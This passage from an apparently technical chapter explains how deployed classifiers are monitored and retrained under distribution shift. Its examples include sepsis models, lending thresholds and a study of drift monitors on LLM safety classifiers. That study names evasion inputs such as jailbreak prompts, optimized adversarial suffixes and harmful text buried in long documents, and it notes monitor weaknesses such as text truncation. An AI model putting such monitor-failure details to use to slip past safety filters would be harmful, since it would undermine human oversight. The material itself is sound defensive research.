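Afdideh and colleagues conclude that both the American and the European rules give manufacturers instructions but no numerical thresholds for acceptable performance. Regulators have good reason to avoid a single threshold for every device, but they could require developers to name the shifts that their accuracy figures cover. Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. That clause does not cover a bank with a fixed lending rule, and the article does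 not require the bank to estimate how much its defence against gaming harms honest applicants.

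## Monitoring and retraining a classifier in use

If a hospital chooses Classifier A because few of its X-rays come from portable machines, it is relying on that share staying low. Someone has to monitor the share and decide what to do if it rises.

### Why failure is silent

A classifier whose accuracy drops keeps giving answers in the same format and at the same speed. A fall from 95% to 80% produces no error message and can go unnoticed until true labels arrive, as Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. A filter for harmful chatbot requests may never get labels for most of the requests it screens.

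A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to its error rate. Confidence depends only on the inputs, so if the definition of sepsis changes, a sepsis classifier's error rate rises while its confidence stays the same. Confidence can also stay high when the inputs change. Leong cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which small changes in the internal features of safety classifiers destroyed their accuracy but left their confidence high.

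Slow declines are especially easy to miss. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland. Models that predicted deaths in hospital worked well for more than a year after training, then gradually got worse. A hospital that checked such a model only during its first year could have concluded that the model needed no further checks.

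### What to watch

Developers can monitor a classifier's inputs, its scores and a labelled sample of cases. Changes in the inputs reveal new equipment, missing measurements or a different mix of patients, often before anyone has a label. Scores are easier to compare because each case has only one, and developers can track their average, their spread and the share of cases flagged. But only the labelled sample shows whether the classifier's answers are right.

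Labelled cases can show whether a classifier's performance has fallen, if they are a random sample. Guan and colleagues describe a basic rule that raises an alarm when a measure such as accuracy falls more than a fixed margin below its value in validation. The choice of measure matters. They cite a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury, which kept ranking patients well while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this drift, so hospitals should also compare the average predicted probability with the share of patients who turn out to be ill.

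Sometimes the model changes while the data stay the same. When researchers repeated a set of radiology questions several months later, GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of them, according to the same review. Developers who use a model hosted by another company can catch such changes by rerunning a fixed set of inputs.

### Setting an alarm

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of a classifier's scores that fell below the cut-off during testing and the share that fall below it now. If 90% of scores were below 0.2 during testing but only 60% of the latest 100 are, the gap at that cut-off is 0.3. Any change in the distribution of scores affects the statistic, and the developers must decide how large a gap should raise an alarm.

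A monitor can miss a shift, or it can raise an alarm when nothing harmful has happened. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 20 separate batches with no shift, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To allow for this, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of ordinary prompts, recorded the largest KS statistic in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima.

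The amount of data determines which shifts a threshold can catch. Afdideh and colleagues compared patients from two hospitals on 34 inputs, with a drift score based on a separate KS test for each input. They set the alarm threshold at 0.30 using data from the first hospital, then drew 100 batches at each batch size from both hospitals.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, second hospital | AUROC of the drift score | Batches from the second hospital that raised an alarm |
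|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 1.00 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital triggered an alarm. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score separated the two hospitals perfectly, but the monitor never triggered an alarm because its threshold was too high for such small batches. A lower threshold for small batches would have detected the shift. The test did not measure whether the model was less accurate at the second hospital, so it shows only that the monitor can distinguish the two hospitals.

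With labels, developers can test the error rate itself and keep testing indefinitely without accumulating false alarms. They start with a balance of 1 and, after each labelled case, multiply it by

1 + λ·(T − μ)

where T is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, μ is the error rate they are willing to accept, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is at most μ, the balance does not grow on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the developers can raise the alarm at 20 with a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

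Suppose μ is 5% and λ is 3. Each error multiplies the balance by 3.85 and each correct answer by 0.85. If the error rate rises to 20%, the balance reaches 20 after about 25 labelled cases on average. Detecting a rise to 10% requires a smaller λ and about 150 cases.

### Monitoring the safety classifiers of language models

Leong's June 2026 study tested score monitoring on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small networks with 86 million parameters, and Leong trained them further on labelled prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

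Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. Leong used five new kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and harmful prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimized against a classifier. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong ran each combination with 20 random orderings, for a total of 800 runs. Each run also had a control stream without a shift.

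The first five columns of figures give the average number of prompts between the start of the shift and the alarm. The last column gives the share of control streams that triggered an alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimized suffixes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
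| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, it raised an alarm before the shift began, on the control stream, or both. The monitor took an average of 39.7 prompts to raise an alarm with a window of 100 scores, and 45.6 with a window of 200.

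The delays are short, but the false alarms would be a burden. If DeBERTa's rate held for every 500 prompts, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would get about 19 false alarms daily. The true rate is uncertain because the control prompts overlapped with those Leong used to set the thresholds.

The tests also made detection easy because nearly all the new prompts were harmful and all the old ones harmless. The scores would have changed even if the classifiers had stayed equally accurate. The test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless material from 200 of the 300 long texts, yet the monitor still raised the alarm quickly. The monitor detects a change in the traffic, and a person must then find out whether the classifier has become less accurate.

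Real shifts are often gradual or affect only part of the traffic. In a simulation, the KS monitor caught at least 80% of shifts only once new prompts made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. A larger reference sample also helps. With 100 reference scores, the alarm threshold for DeBERTa was 0.292, and the monitor caught 4 of 10 streams in which paraphrases gradually rose to 30% of the traffic. With 500, the threshold fell to 0.187 and the monitor caught all 10.

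Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong added harmless conversations, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate on the mixed traffic rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

### Updating after an alarm

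After an alarm, the right update depends on what has changed. Recomputing the scores is enough for label shift, and converting the units is enough when a laboratory has changed how it reports results. Concept shift usually requires new labels and retraining.

Automatic corrections made without new labels can fail without obvious signs, just as the classifier can. After each alarm, Leong's system reweighted old labelled cases to resemble the new traffic and used them to build prediction sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the method could separate old cases from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old case the same minimum weight of 0.1, and the reweighting had almost no effect. The effective sample size was the full 300 cases, which is normally a good sign, so developers could have detected the failure only from the average weight, which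 was far below 1.

Compressing the classifiers' internal features to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But the old labelled cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a test of covariate shift alone. Leong also did not measure how often the prediction sets contained both labels.

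### Moving a sepsis model to a new site

Anyone updating a classifier with labelled data must decide how much of the old model to keep. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared five strategies on 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases: MIMIC-IV, from one American hospital; eICU, from many American hospitals; and HiRID, from one Swiss hospital. The models predicted sepsis six hours ahead from 48 measurements that change over time, such as pulse and laboratory results.

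The strategies were:

- Direct use: apply the old model unchanged.
- Transfer: start from the old model and continue training on local data. Fine-tuning updates only the last layers, while retraining updates all of them.
- Local training: train a new model on local data alone.
- Domain adaptation: train on old and local data together, with a penalty such as CORAL for differences between the two sites' features.
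- Fusion: pool the old and local data without a penalty.

The researchers moved models in both directions between HiRID and each American database. They used three types of neural network and between 5% and 100% of the local training data. The table gives AUROC for one type, a convolutional network.

| Old site and new site | Old model unchanged | Local training, 5% of data | Local training, 20% | Local training, all data |
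|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.702 |

A local model trained on all the local data beat the old model by 0.06 to 0.09. When the local model was trained on only 5% of the data, the old model was better at HiRID and MIMIC-IV but slightly worse at eICU, probably in part because 5% of eICU is about 5,000 stays, compared with about 1,200 at HiRID.

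The best strategy depended on how many local stays were available for training. With up to 8,000, retraining did best on average, followed by fusion. Between 8,000 and 32,000, domain adaptation did best and varied least. Above 32,000, fusion had the highest AUROC across all networks, while retraining was best for the convolutional network. Fine-tuning, the usual method in the literature, lagged throughout.

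Refitting the last layer plausibly works less well on the intensive-care databases than on the bird photographs. It worked on the photographs because the network had already learned what birds look like, but the intensive-care databases differ in the measurements themselves. Depending on the pair of databases, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements differed significantly in average, variance, minimum and maximum. Values for one type of white blood cell ran from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, possibly because laboratories reported them differently. A new last layer cannot easily repair features that depend on such inputs.

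The ranking is less certain when there is a lot of local data. HiRID has too few stays to count as a large local dataset, so it was the old site in all those comparisons. It had the least data to contribute, which favours strategies that rely on local data. The researchers also tuned the strength of the domain adaptation penalty but barely adjusted fine-tuning. A hospital can use domain adaptation or fusion only if the old site shares its patient data. A hospital that receives only a finished model should retrain it, which usually beat training from scratch.

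### When retraining feeds the shift

If the classifier causes the shift, an update changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict performative. D(θ) is again the distribution that model θ brings about, and performative risk is the model's expected loss on it. Repeated retraining chooses the next model by minimizing the loss on data that the current one produced:

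θ_next = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that result from its own deployment.

One of their examples can describe lending to equal numbers of strong and weak borrowers. The model predicts that strong borrowers repay with probability ½ + θ and weak ones with probability ½ − θ. Strong borrowers actually repay with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and weak ones with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ, because a higher predicted chance of repaying gets a borrower a cheaper loan, which is easier to repay. The loss is the squared error.

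A model trained on data from before deployment has θ = 0.2 and predicts that 70% of strong borrowers will repay, but 74% do once it is in use. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and 75% repay. The optimal model has θ = 0.333. It predicts 83.3% for strong borrowers and 16.7% for weak ones, although 76.7% and 23.3% repay. Its loss is still lower than the retrained model's (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions push outcomes closer to certainty. It achieves this partly by making more weak borrowers default, so a lower performative risk is not always better for the people concerned.

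Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it. With two routes, a system that retrains on the latest traffic could switch between them forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under three conditions:

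- The loss is strongly convex in θ: it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ.
- The loss is smooth: its gradient in θ changes by at most β per unit of change in either θ or the data.
- The data respond gently: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖, where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the only stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, at most about a thousandth of the distance remains after ten rounds. The stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one if the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data. Retraining may not converge if any one of the three conditions fails.

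Repeated retraining can settle on a bad model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges to the one with the highest performative risk. Suppose a fund forecasts that a share will rise by θ and buys θ units. Trading costs ½θ², and the purchase itself pushes the price up by 0.75θ, so the fund earns 0.75θ² − ½θ² = 0.25θ². If it forecasts 1, the price rises by 0.75, so it forecasts 0.75 next time. The price then rises by 0.5625. Each round of retraining lowers both the forecast and the profit, and both approach zero.

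### Where the bank's retraining stops

The example of the bank with a single score shows how stable and optimal thresholds differ. As before, everyone within 0.25 below the threshold moves up to it. Suppose that scores come in steps of 0.01, that the bank eventually learns whether every applicant would have repaid, and that it changes the threshold only if the latest data favour another one.

At a threshold of 0.50, the applicants who have moved up to it repay 37.5% of the time. Based on this data, the bank raises the threshold to 0.51 to reject them. A new group moves up to 0.51 and also repays less than half the time. The bank keeps raising the threshold until it reaches 0.63, where the group that moved up repays 50.5% of the time, so the bank has no reason to reject it.

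The bank would also stay at any other threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 if it started there, because these are the Nash thresholds of Milli and colleagues. Only the Stackelberg threshold, 0.75, is optimal for the bank. Its accuracy there is 75%, compared with 73.6% at 0.63.

Starting with a stricter rule doesn't help. At a threshold of 0.90, the bank sees rejected applicants between 0.50 and 0.65 who would have repaid, so it lowers the threshold to 0.50, and the threshold starts rising again. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable model does not apply because 0-1 loss is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

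The bank cannot learn that 0.75 is better from data collected under one threshold, because those data show only how applicants behaved under that threshold. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can check whether a model is stable using the data it produces, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce. The bank could announce different thresholds to two random groups of applicants and compare the results. To distinguish 0.63 from 0.70 reliably, it would need about 21,000 applicants in each group, because their accuracies differ by only 1.2 points.

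### Shifts that are only partly model-induced

In practice, a recession can change the bank's applicants while they are responding to its rule. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two in one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

At time t, a share α_t of the data comes from a distribution P_t that the model does not affect, and the rest depends on the model. The stable model can then change over time, so the question is how closely retraining follows it.

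The unresponsive share of the data, α_t, makes retraining steadier. Each round multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)·εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.2, the original theorem gives no guarantee, but if 40% of the data do not respond, the factor is 0.72 and retraining moves the model toward the stable one. If P_t changes quickly, though, the stable model may have changed by the time the bank finishes retraining.

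Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit data on 30,000 people, assuming that applicants adjust the features they can change. With a fixed outside distribution, retraining had the lowest loss when the unresponsive share remained large, but a large share was a disadvantage when that distribution changed at random in every round. A bank that retrains on its latest data can therefore keep up with slow changes in the economy but may lag behind sudden ones.

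For the bank's threshold, by contrast, retraining may never settle if even 1% of applicants are unresponsive, because then no Nash threshold exists. If the bank had enough data to notice the few rejected applicants who would have repaid, it would lower its threshold from 0.63 back to 0.50, raise it again, and keep repeating the cycle.

### When a good classifier looks bad

Fybish and Susnjak point out that acting on a prediction to prevent an outcome can make the model look worse. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of those cases. The records then show 30 correct flags, so the positive predictive value appears to fall from 50% to 30%.

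Retraining on these records would be dangerous because the new model would learn that patients with these warning signs often stay well. It would give them lower scores, and they would miss the early treatment that kept them well. Schools that use predictions to help students at risk of dropping out face the same problem. For loans, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default at a given interest rate, so that the model accounts for the bank's own decision. A hospital could similarly record who received early treatment and predict the risk without it, although it would need data on some comparable untreated patients.

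### When to withdraw a classifier

Afdideh and colleagues propose separate rules for approving a new version of a model and for raising an alarm about the version in use. In their sepsis example, a new version is rejected if its sensitivity on a fixed test is below 0.65. Otherwise, it is sent to clinicians if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723. The researchers chose these limits for illustration and say that a real product would need limits based on an analysis of possible harm.

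Whether a new version is approved can depend on how well the version in use is working. One new version with a sensitivity of 0.702 went to clinicians for review. The next had a sensitivity of 0.697, but the system approved it because the version in use had set off an alarm, and a slightly weaker replacement can be better than a failing model. In the last round, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The new version's sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the version in use also failed, so the hospital had no model it could safely run.

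A fixed test can become out of date. In their second example, a model that outlines brain tumours, the rules rejected five updates in a row because scores on the fixed test fell from 0.742 to 0.698. During the first four updates, scores on new scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931. The rejections protect patients like those in the fixed test, but a hospital whose patient population has changed permanently would need a new test.

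Whether to withdraw a classifier should depend on what would replace it. Suppose radiologists working without Classifier A would err on 10% of X-rays. A's error rate is 3% + 37% × the share of X-rays that are portable, so it exceeds 10% when that share passes about 19%. Below that share, A is still worth using even if it does worse than it did in testing. Above it, the hospital could stop using A on portable X-rays and keep it for the rest, where it errs on 3%.

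The hospital should settle these limits before deployment, along with who can switch the classifier off and who will take over its work. If errors are irreversible, the hospital should suspend the classifier as soon as an alarm points to serious harm, and collect labels while doctors make the decisions. If errors are easy to correct, it can keep the classifier running during the audit. If nobody can obtain labels and the inputs have moved outside the tested range, the hospital no longer has evidence that the classifier works and should withdraw it.
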